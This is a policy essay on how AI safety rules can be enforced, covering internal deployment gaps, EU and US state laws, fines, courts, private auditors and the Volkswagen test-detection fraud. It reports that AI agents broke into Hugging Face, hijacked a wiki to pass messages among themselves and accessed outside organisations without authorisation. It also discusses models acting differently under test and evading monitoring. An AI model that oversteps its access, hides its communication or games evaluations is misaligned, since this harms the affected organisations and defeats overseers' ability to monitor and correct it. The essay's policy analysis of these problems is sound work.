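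Critics answer that waiting has a cost even when the model turns out to be safe. Suppose a new model is worth $500 million a month to the people who would use it. A ten-month wait then costs them $5 billion. The wait is worthwhile if the review lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, an expected saving of $10 billion, but not if the model could never have caused such a disaster. The critics are therefore right about most releases, while the supporters have a strong case for the few that bring a new dangerous ability. Requiring only those few to wait would also shorten the queue.

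Stoica adds the objection that worries governments most. If rules slow American companies considerably while other countries press ahead, the result will be "a shift in leadership and influence" rather than safer AI worldwide. For example, a company with a six-month lead over its foreign rivals would release its models four months after theirs if it faced a ten-month review.

But that company would still have its lead in the laboratory. If the office kept up with applications, models would appear as often as before, each ten months late, and the delay would not grow. Progress would slow only if the company needed the income from one model to pay for the next, or if the rule also covered development and use inside the company. Foreign designers who wanted to sell in the same country would also have to wait, and China already requires officials to clear public chatbots before release.

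The objection is therefore strongest against long reviews by a single country. If that country had a six-month lead, a one-month wait would use up only a sixth of it, but a ten-month wait would put the country behind its rivals. A government that wanted the longer wait would need either an agreement with those rivals or good evidence that the model was dangerous enough to justify falling behind.

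## Whether the rules can be enforced against designers who hide, refuse or fail

A waiting period binds only the designers who apply for approval. Others may keep a system secret, refuse to hand over evidence, or promise safeguards and fail to run them. To stop them, a government has to learn that the system exists, obtain evidence about it, impose a penalty large enough to matter, and defend that penalty in court. If an agency had an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each step, it would succeed at all four only 41% of the time.

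### Models that never leave the company

Regulators find out about most products because companies sell them, which lets customers complain, rivals buy a copy and researchers run tests. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal deployment, where only employees use a model, produces none of these signals. Such a model may also be riskier than the version on sale, because companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let a model change the company's code or start training other models.

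A regulator may need a company's records to prove that a law covers the company, but have no power to demand them until it has proved this. Suppose a law covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and lets officials demand documents only from the companies it covers. Officials suspect a little-known firm, which replies that the law doesn't apply to it. The firm's computing records would settle the question, but officials can't demand them without first showing that the firm is covered.

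Kwon and Casper found much the same problem in the bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025. Designers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. The bill would ban companies from deploying a system without taking part in its evaluation program, but it counts a system as deployed only when people outside the company can use it. The ban would therefore not affect a system kept in-house, and a company could ignore the law for years without anybody noticing.

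New York will partly address this problem by requiring large designers to register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and to renew the registration every two years. California has no such register. But a register lists companies, not the models they are running. A legislature could address the problem more directly by presuming that the law covers any company with enough advanced chips until the company shows otherwise. Hibbard's burden of proof would then apply to whether the law covers a company as well as to safety.

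Regulators can find leading companies such as OpenAI without a register, but they lack knowledge of those companies' newest models. California and New York both require large designers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines "extensively". The regular reports on internal risks are summaries, which neither state can check against the underlying data.

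These reports can also go out of date between one quarter and the next. A company might assess a model in January, then train it every day on its own code and connect it to new tools. By March the model might be able to do much more, even though no single change was large enough to require an update under the threshold the company sets.

### Which laws covered the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 tested these laws. OpenAI's technical report attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that the company used only internally (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

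Whether the EU's AI Act covered the research model is disputed. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026) that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development before that moment. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls this a structural loophole, because the models that got out of control were still in testing.

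The European Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pistillo's (2025) memo for the safety organisation Apollo Research, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use, along with the objections to them. One objection is that the Act has an exception for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that exception is narrow and should not protect a company that uses a model to build its next product.

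The Act's preamble supports both sides of the dispute over whether the duties cover models used only inside the company that built them. One sentence exempts a model used for purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights, but the next says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the duties. Preambles guide judges but do not bind them, so the question will stay open until a court answers it. Even if the duties do cover internal models, they may not apply to one that a company runs only on computers in the United States.

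European officials learned of the break-in from OpenAI, which published the blog post that Benifei complained about. The company also notified the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). Officials could not have learned much sooner under any reporting duty, because OpenAI itself took about a week to discover that its agents were responsible.

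Another incident shows how much reporting depends on the company's judgement. Independent researchers announced in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Euractiv notes that it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be.

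OpenAI did eventually report another incident, in which its agents had taken over a German-language wiki to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the code of practice allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to people, property or the environment. When a model does something nobody intended and causes no measurable damage, neither deadline clearly applies. Yet a regulator would most like to hear about these cases, because they may warn of something worse.

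California's SB 53 has a similar gap. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its designer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody died at Hugging Face, and the agents were being tested for hacking, so lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI had to report anything to the state.

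California sued OpenAI anyway on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). That charge is much wider than breaking a published safety framework, the main thing SB 53 lets the state punish. A month earlier, eight other states had sued the company over claims that ChatGPT was safe, especially for children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) describes the growing number of cases.

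A lawsuit of this kind avoids some of the problems with specialised AI laws. The state doesn't need to show that a model crossed a computing threshold or that anybody released it, and a court can order the company to disclose internal documents. But the state must prove its case, and it can usually sue only after something has gone wrong. Suing afterwards may be good enough for harms that a company can pay for, such as a break-in at another firm, but it is a poor way to prevent an epidemic.

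### The AI Office's first requests

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel designers to produce evidence, and it used that power on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the recipients, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent designers of general-purpose models a letter headed "Simple request for information". Designers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Huxiu puts the number of recipients at more than 30, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though the Commission did not publish the full list.

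The office asked how designers protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent outside testing, and how they monitor models after release. It also pursued companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests also covered copyright. From such broad questions the office can learn which companies have done their paperwork, but not whether any particular answer is true.

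The Commission then issued a stronger warning on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control, and that in extreme cases officials could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

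In October Virkkunen revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their summer incidents. In Anthropic's case, a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. In November the Commission questioned both companies again. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

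These questions were better than those of August, but the office was still only asking questions more than three months after it gained its powers and four months after the break-in. The October issue of Uuk's newsletter reported criticism in Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement, including from an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The November letter from Pour Demain and others urged governments to make sure the office moved on to evaluations, and then to fines and market removal where necessary. Benifei told Soares that the office already had the legal powers but needed political backing, money and expertise to use them immediately.

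In the Commission's defence, it has to evaluate a model before it can order the designer to reduce a systemic risk, and a badly prepared order might not survive an appeal. The first requests also get companies' answers in writing. If an incident later shows that OpenAI described its monitoring falsely, the Commission can fine it for the false answer without proving that the monitoring was inadequate.

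The Commission's strongest power is to withdraw a model from the market, but it cannot do this in cases like Hugging Face, where the model was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company could also say it had shut the model down and was using a different one. Pandit suggested placing requirements on the company's conduct, such as keeping models off the internet until it has fixed the safety problem.

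### Employees who know

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company is hiding a model or misreporting a test. The AI Office has opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI companies, and McNeil reports that the office may also interview company staff during an investigation. Both methods can work even if the office doesn't know which documents to request.

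California's SB 53 requires large designers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates on the investigation to any employee who uses it. Kwon and Casper note that the law's whistleblower protections cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Any other engineer who saw a worrying test result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct. That law might not help if the result revealed a danger but the company had broken no rule. New York's act has no equivalent protections.

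Hibbard counted on insiders to speak up. He wrote that a wealthy and open society had "lots of whistle blowers" and that exciting news had a way of getting out. Current and former employees of AI companies have since spoken publicly about safety, which partly supports him. But an employee has to recognise the problem, understand that it matters legally, and risk a career and perhaps shares worth millions. At OpenAI in July 2026, nobody could blow the whistle at first, because the staff running the test did not know what their agents were doing.

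Paying informants would help. The SEC pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. If a tip about a hidden model led to a $1.5 billion fine, the informant would receive at least $150 million under the same formula, enough to compensate even a well-paid AI researcher for the loss of a career.

### What a fine has to cost

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. The AI Office can fine a designer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with an annual turnover of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion. If it has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected fine is at most $150 million.

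The same company sells about $4.2 billion worth of services a month. If obeying the rule delays a new model by a month and the company loses all those sales, obeying costs 28 times the expected fine. A real delay would cost much less, because customers would keep paying for older models and some would buy the new one later. But the expected fine would exceed the cost of the delay only if the delay cost less than 3.6% of a month's sales. Even if the company were certain to be caught, the maximum fine would equal only 11 days of sales.

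The state laws are far weaker. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Law | Maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in sales | Expected fine at a 10% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | $300,000 |
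| California, each violation | $1 million | $100,000 |

A company of this size earns $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. The state would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to match the European maximum. Fines of this size are financially negligible, but they might influence a company that cares about its reputation or fears that a court finding will help other people sue it.

Refusal is easier to deter than concealment. The AI Office will always notice when a company ignores its request, so the company faces the full $1.5 billion fine. Sensible companies will therefore answer, and a dishonest one will answer vaguely or leave something out. The Commission can also fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer, but it has to learn the truth from someone else to prove that an answer was misleading.

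Raising the chance of detection has the same effect on the expected fine as raising the fine. At a 50% chance, the expected fine in the European example is $750 million. A government could reach that chance with resident inspectors, rewards for informants and records that designers cannot alter, without persuading a legislature to approve fines that sound ruinous. Higher detection is also fairer, since a system that catches one offender in ten has to punish that one heavily enough to make up for the nine it misses.

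Exclusion from a market can cost more than any fine. If a fifth of the company's sales were in the EU, a three-month ban would cost it $2.5 billion. But the ban would also hurt every European business that builds its services on the company's models, and the American government would probably object. Designers know that officials will hesitate to use a penalty that does so much damage to other people.

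Compensation could supplement fines, but Europe's rules on compensation also have a gap. The Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Benifei and Uuk about who should pay for harm during testing. Gori says that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. That defence suits a stolen product better than an AI agent that escaped because its designer contained it poorly.

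In the United States, a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would make designers liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen. Kornbluh (2026) writes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the bill would also have government-assigned testers check models before broad internal use, so a company could not avoid review by keeping its model in-house.

### What the courts leave to an agency

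A designer facing a billion-dollar penalty will appeal, and American courts now defer less to agencies' readings of the law. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's view.

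Suppose Congress regulated models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a designer used a second model to write much of the training data. An agency might decide that the second model's computing counts towards the total. Under *Chevron*, a court would probably have accepted that interpretation if it was reasonable. After *Loper Bright*, a judge with no experience of training models would decide the best reading of "trained", and the whole regime might depend on that reading.

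Courts can still respect agencies' technical findings under the ruling. A judge reviewing an agency's conclusion that a model's filters failed 2% of the time would still ask mainly whether the agency had good evidence and explained its reasoning. In 2025 the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' factual choices in environmental reviews. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion to set a threshold. Hibbard's reviewers would therefore keep much of their authority to judge what a system does, but lose some of their authority to decide which systems the law covers.

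Two other doctrines would make it harder for an agency to regulate AI with older powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. An order halting the country's most valuable AI model under a general consumer law would probably be challenged on that ground. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that a person accused of securities fraud is entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties. An AI regulator seeking similar penalties might also have to prove its case to a jury.

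The Court has also made agency heads less independent. Since 1935, Congress had been able to protect the members of many regulatory commissions from being fired without good cause. Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, writes that the Court has now let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. Even if a reviewer does everything right, the agency might drop the case because the designer has friends in the White House.

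Supporters of these rulings reply that judges should interpret the law and that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. This is a serious argument, especially for a technology that may affect everyone. But the power to vote out a president offers less protection when enforcement has to stay consistent for longer than one presidential term, and designers can plan around an election.

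Kornbluh proposes relying less on agencies' discretion. Congress would write specific duties and firm deadlines into the law, with default rules that take effect if the agency misses a deadline, as Congress did for hazardous waste. Citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce them. Such a law would be easier to defend in court and harder for a president to neglect. But specific rules go out of date fastest, and AI is changing quickly enough to need flexible ones. The courts are nonetheless pushing Congress towards precise statutes.

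European judges have traditionally given the Commission more discretion in technical matters, but they can also be slow and demanding. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its dominance. An EU court annulled the fine in 2022 because the Commission's economic analysis was inadequate, and the EU's highest court upheld that ruling in 2024, fifteen years after the fine. The Commission had meanwhile imposed a smaller fine for part of the same conduct. At the rate of progress METR currently measures, an AI designer would release dozens of generations of models during such a case.

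### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel fraud casts doubt on the idea that prior approval and heavy penalties will keep designers honest. From 2008 the company sold diesel cars in the United States that appeared to meet strict limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. American regulators approved each model year based on laboratory tests. The cars' software detected these tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and only then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

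The regulators did not catch this themselves. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, paid engineers at West Virginia University less than $100,000 to drive three diesel cars with emissions-measuring equipment in the boot. The Council had hoped to show Europe how clean American diesels were. Two of the three cars were Volkswagens, and both polluted far more on the road than the law allowed.

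Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still broke the limit. In 2015, California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve the next year's diesels until the company explained the difference. Volkswagen confessed in September. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. The scandal cost the company more than €30 billion in fines, repairs and settlements, and two employees went to prison in the United States.

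The burden of proof failed for about six years because Volkswagen knew exactly what would satisfy the reviewers. It eventually worked because the reviewers had an unexplained discrepancy and could withhold approval without finding the code responsible. Volkswagen had to explain the results or lose a year's sales, which is the incentive Hibbard described.

The fraud eventually cost Volkswagen about 15% of its annual turnover, five times the maximum share that a company can be fined under the EU's AI Act. The size of the penalty did not deter the managers involved, who presumably expected never to pay it. A cheap test that they had not anticipated led to the fraud's discovery.

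Similar cheating would be harder to catch in AI. The engineers in West Virginia could obtain and drive the cars, but outsiders can't get access to a model that a company uses only internally. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the deceptive software deliberately, so investigators could look for code and emails that proved it. A frontier model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending or knowing it. A law that punished only deliberate cheating would not cover such a case. Regulators would do better to hold designers responsible for any large difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, whatever the cause, and to compare the two themselves by sampling records of ordinary use.

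### Hidden projects and handicapped outlaws

Hibbard thought that having to hide computers and staff would handicap uncooperative designers, and that large companies and government agencies would cooperate if enforcement was aggressive. He also thought that if the public became frightened enough, the government might build safe AI itself, with a budget on the scale of national defence.

His point about computers still holds for the largest systems. The ten thousand B200 chips that could reach the EU's threshold in 13 days would need more than four months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 20 megawatts, about as much as 16,000 American homes. Someone has to sell the chips, supply the power and maintain the building, so a criminal gang could not easily do this in secret.

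But 20 megawatts is modest for a commercial data centre. Satellite photographs can show the building and electricity records can show its demand, but neither can show whether the chips are training a frontier model or serving videos. A company that rents computing from several providers would be even harder to notice. Better training methods also keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, so a project too small to attract attention this year may be able to build what only the largest companies could build two years ago.

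Most of the trouble so far has come from established companies rather than the outlaws Hibbard imagined. The systems that got loose in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which operate openly and publish long safety reports. Such companies don't need to hide computers or recruit staff secretly. They can cooperate with regulators on most things and keep quiet about one model or one bad result. The best protection against that is the chance that an employee, an outside tester or a victim will reveal what a company has withheld.

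Hibbard's hopes about other countries have fared worse. He expected non-democracies to disappear gradually and democracies to learn to work together. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that tracks political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024. The United States, the democracy where most of the leading designers work, resists international rules for AI more than any other country. According to Kornbluh, President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. China, which Hibbard would have listed among the dangers, already requires clearance before a chatbot is released to the public.

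A country with rules can still influence designers in a country without them. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell models in Europe, and few large designers would give up a market of 450 million people. This pressure works for products, but it does little about a foreign company's internal models, which can do harm in Europe without being sold there, or about models that a foreign designer publishes for anyone to download.

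Chips offer a second point of control, as Hibbard's proposal for certified chips anticipated. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print them. A small group of governments could therefore refuse to supply any country that did not allow inspections. The United States would have to join, and smuggling would weaken the scheme. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

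A treaty would be better than a blockade, and there has been some progress towards one. According to Uuk, Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed and the EU supports. Virkkunen is also pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. After Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026, von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss a treaty with American legislators, though she expected it to take time. Even willing countries would have to agree on what inspectors could see. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a storeroom, but an AI inspector would need access to a company's computing records and unreleased models, which are among its most valuable secrets. Governments that cannot yet demand this access from companies at home would have to grant it to foreign inspectors.

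## Private auditors and AI tools in place of government reviewers

A government that cannot supply enough reviewers could let private organisations examine designers for a fee, or use AI models to read the evidence. Hibbard's argument would still hold with either substitute if designers had to satisfy a capable checker before going ahead. But a designer that could choose a lenient checker or ignore the verdict would no longer have a reason to explain itself.

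### How a regulatory market works

The best-known scheme for private checking comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their five-step scheme would have governments decide what AI regulation must achieve and let private firms compete to achieve it.

1. The government sets outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
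2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. The law requires every AI company in the field to hire a licensed regulator, which can then set requirements, inspect the company and collect fines.
4. Companies may switch regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency.
5. The government keeps measuring the outcomes, and suspends or revokes the licence of any regulator that falls short.

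A private regulator of self-driving cars might, for example, take data directly from the vehicles and use machine learning to detect risky driving. Hadfield and Clark think that firms would invent many such tools if they could sell them. They doubt that government engineers would do the same, even if the state could hire the best ones, because public employees lack the incentive and the support. That is too pessimistic, since the UK's AI Security Institute built Inspect, a free program for testing models that many outside evaluators now use. A better argument for private regulators is that they can pay more than the civil service scale allows, though they would still recruit from the same small group of experts.

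The government is supposed to keep private regulators from competing on leniency by revoking the licences of lax ones, but this works only if it can tell which ones are lax. Suppose officials can recognise a regulator that misses more than half of the dangerous flaws in its clients' systems, but cannot make finer distinctions. Regulators that catch 70% and 50% of the flaws will both keep their licences. The laxer one is probably cheaper and rejects fewer designs, so companies will prefer it, and the stricter one will have to relax its standards or lose its clients.

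Officials can judge private regulators by results when the harm is common. Car accidents, for example, happen often enough to show within a year or two which regulators' clients are doing badly. Epidemics that AI models helped to start would be too rare for such a comparison. For the gravest risks, the government would have to judge a regulator's methods, which is close to the task it wanted to hand over.

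Hadfield and Clark also concede that competition may fail where only two or three companies build a type of AI. With ten frontier designers and five private regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one annoyed client could halve its income.

### Verification organisations in American law

American legislators have mostly taken up a version of this idea called the independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private body that checks designers against a safety standard. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the model legislation to a non-profit called Fathom. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five of these organisations. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it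 completely.

A legal advantage of this kind can be worth a lot. If a company faces a 5% chance of a $2 billion judgment and a certificate halves that chance, the certificate saves it $50 million on average. But a company that expects to fail the check can release its model without applying.

AI Frontiers reports that California's SB 813 would have shielded certified designers from lawsuits, but that the bill failed. However, StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, along with AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes a system for certifying organisations with enough expertise to review models for safety risks and recommend remedies, but does not mention a shield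 against lawsuits.

Other legislators would make checks compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest designers to hire licensed verification organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. An Illinois law signed the same month requires major frontier designers to have an independent audit every year. Virginia has only asked a commission to study the subject.

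The Massachusetts Senate voted in July to have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the House version of the bill has no such provision. The bill lapses if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Auditing a company is no substitute for testing its models, because an auditor can confirm that the company followed all its own procedures without finding out whether the models are dangerous.

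### What auditors would need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for private auditing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. The paper argues that publishing more information would not be enough, because many important details are confidential for good reasons and need an expert to interpret them, and that relying entirely on governments for the necessary expertise, capacity and agility would be unwise. Staffing figures support these doubts about governments more strongly in Brussels and Washington than in London. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out the audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the proposal as well as experience of the work.

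An auditor would need to see a model's internals, how the company trained it, and how the company divides its computing power among projects. Records of computing use could reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned. The auditor would also interview staff and read records of how managers made safety decisions. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI tool might summarise material that the company could not hand over.

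Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal deployment of models. They also want findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change. An auditor might study a company's management once a year, do a new review after a major release or incident, and run automatic checks in between.

The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, and the paper calls this the peak of current practice. The second level requires more access to confidential information and less trust in the company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would allow an auditor to rule out serious deception by the company.

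Boeing and Volkswagen deceived their regulators by withholding or falsifying information. On this scale, no AI auditor could yet be sure of catching a designer that did the same. Government reviewers would have the same technical problem, though they could have legal powers to demand documents and punish lies. A private auditor has only the access that its contract or a law provides.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

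AI Frontiers' main objection is that designers would usually select and pay the organisations that certify them. Auditors would then have a reason to be lenient, because finding too much wrong could lose them the client. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities the banks had created, and the agencies gave their best ratings to many that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark use the agencies as a warning, but blame their failure on the lack of government oversight and the agencies' protection from liability.

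The best experiment on the problem took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required heavily polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and send the results to the pollution regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half to be audited under new rules and kept the rest under the old system.

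| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who paid | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Checks on the auditor | Few | Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had chosen a convenient number. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

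Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new rules. Their staff had the same skills in both cases, so the false reports came from incentives, not incompetence. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a common measure of how widely results vary). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator could shut them down.

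The experiment shows that an audit system can produce almost worthless reports, and that a government can improve it greatly without replacing the auditors. It does not show which change caused the improvement, because the researchers made all the changes at once. An AI audit would also be harder to recheck than a pollution audit. An engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again and compare the result with the auditor's, but two honest experts can read the same safety case and disagree about whether a model has hidden aims. The Gujarat auditors lacked only honesty, since they knew how to measure smoke, but even honest AI auditors may not know how to test for a danger.

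Legislators' proposals from late 2026 address parts of this problem. The Beyer–Jacobs bill (the SAFE AI Act) goes furthest on who chooses the tester. The government would assign testers, so a designer could not shop for a lenient one, but reproducing what the researchers did in Gujarat would also require paying testers from a common fund. The sponsors have published only an outline and are still collecting advice on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They also plan civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. In a remark that fairly summarizes Hibbard's burden of proof, Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use.

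*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises a report that the governor commissioned and whose advisers included Hadfield. Under the report's proposals, the state would set baseline safety standards, companies would undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and officials could order a shutdown in an emergency. Kornbluh adds that state-licensed auditors would oversee the largest laboratories continuously. Licensing can let a state exclude incompetent auditors and punish dishonest ones, but auditors still have an incentive to please their clients unless the state also controls who hires whom.

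The report is only a set of recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI asked Newsom to call a special session instead of waiting. In December, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on a bill called the Assure Act. Its auditors would work inside the companies, much like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, but they would not be public officials.

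Anthropic's draft bill would require less. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that companies could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The fee rule would stop a company from paying only for favorable results, but the Gujarat auditors had a reason to lie even without such an arrangement, because they knew the factory could hire someone else.

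AI Frontiers would rather require designers to buy liability insurance, so that the people assessing the risk stand to lose their own money. Insurers would have good reason to look closely at common and moderately expensive harms, but too little reason to worry about a catastrophe, because no insurer can lose more than it owns. A 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $10 billion to society, but at most $100 million to an insurer with $10 billion in capital. The nuclear industry ran into this limit in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident and Congress capped the industry's liability.

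### Whether officials can judge the auditors

Officials who cannot judge whether an AI design is safe may also be unable to judge whether a private auditor is competent. If so, they would have to take the auditor's verdict on trust. The FAA was in much the same position with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Hadfield and Clark reply that overseeing a few regulators is easier than overseeing a whole industry. A government might deal with five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and could compare their results. Rival regulators would also have a reason to report one another for cheating. This is a good answer for ordinary uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, but it is much less helpful for frontier models, where the government would oversee about five regulators instead of about ten designers.

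Officials can test auditors with planted flaws, just as they could test their own reviewers. Given 20 flawed safety cases, a firm that usually catches 70% of such flaws would find about 14, while one that catches 30% would find about six. A small government office could run this test on every auditor in the market, though it could plant only the kinds of flaws its experts had thought of. The government would have to keep some expertise of its own to design the flaws and notice when auditors had learned to recognise the test.

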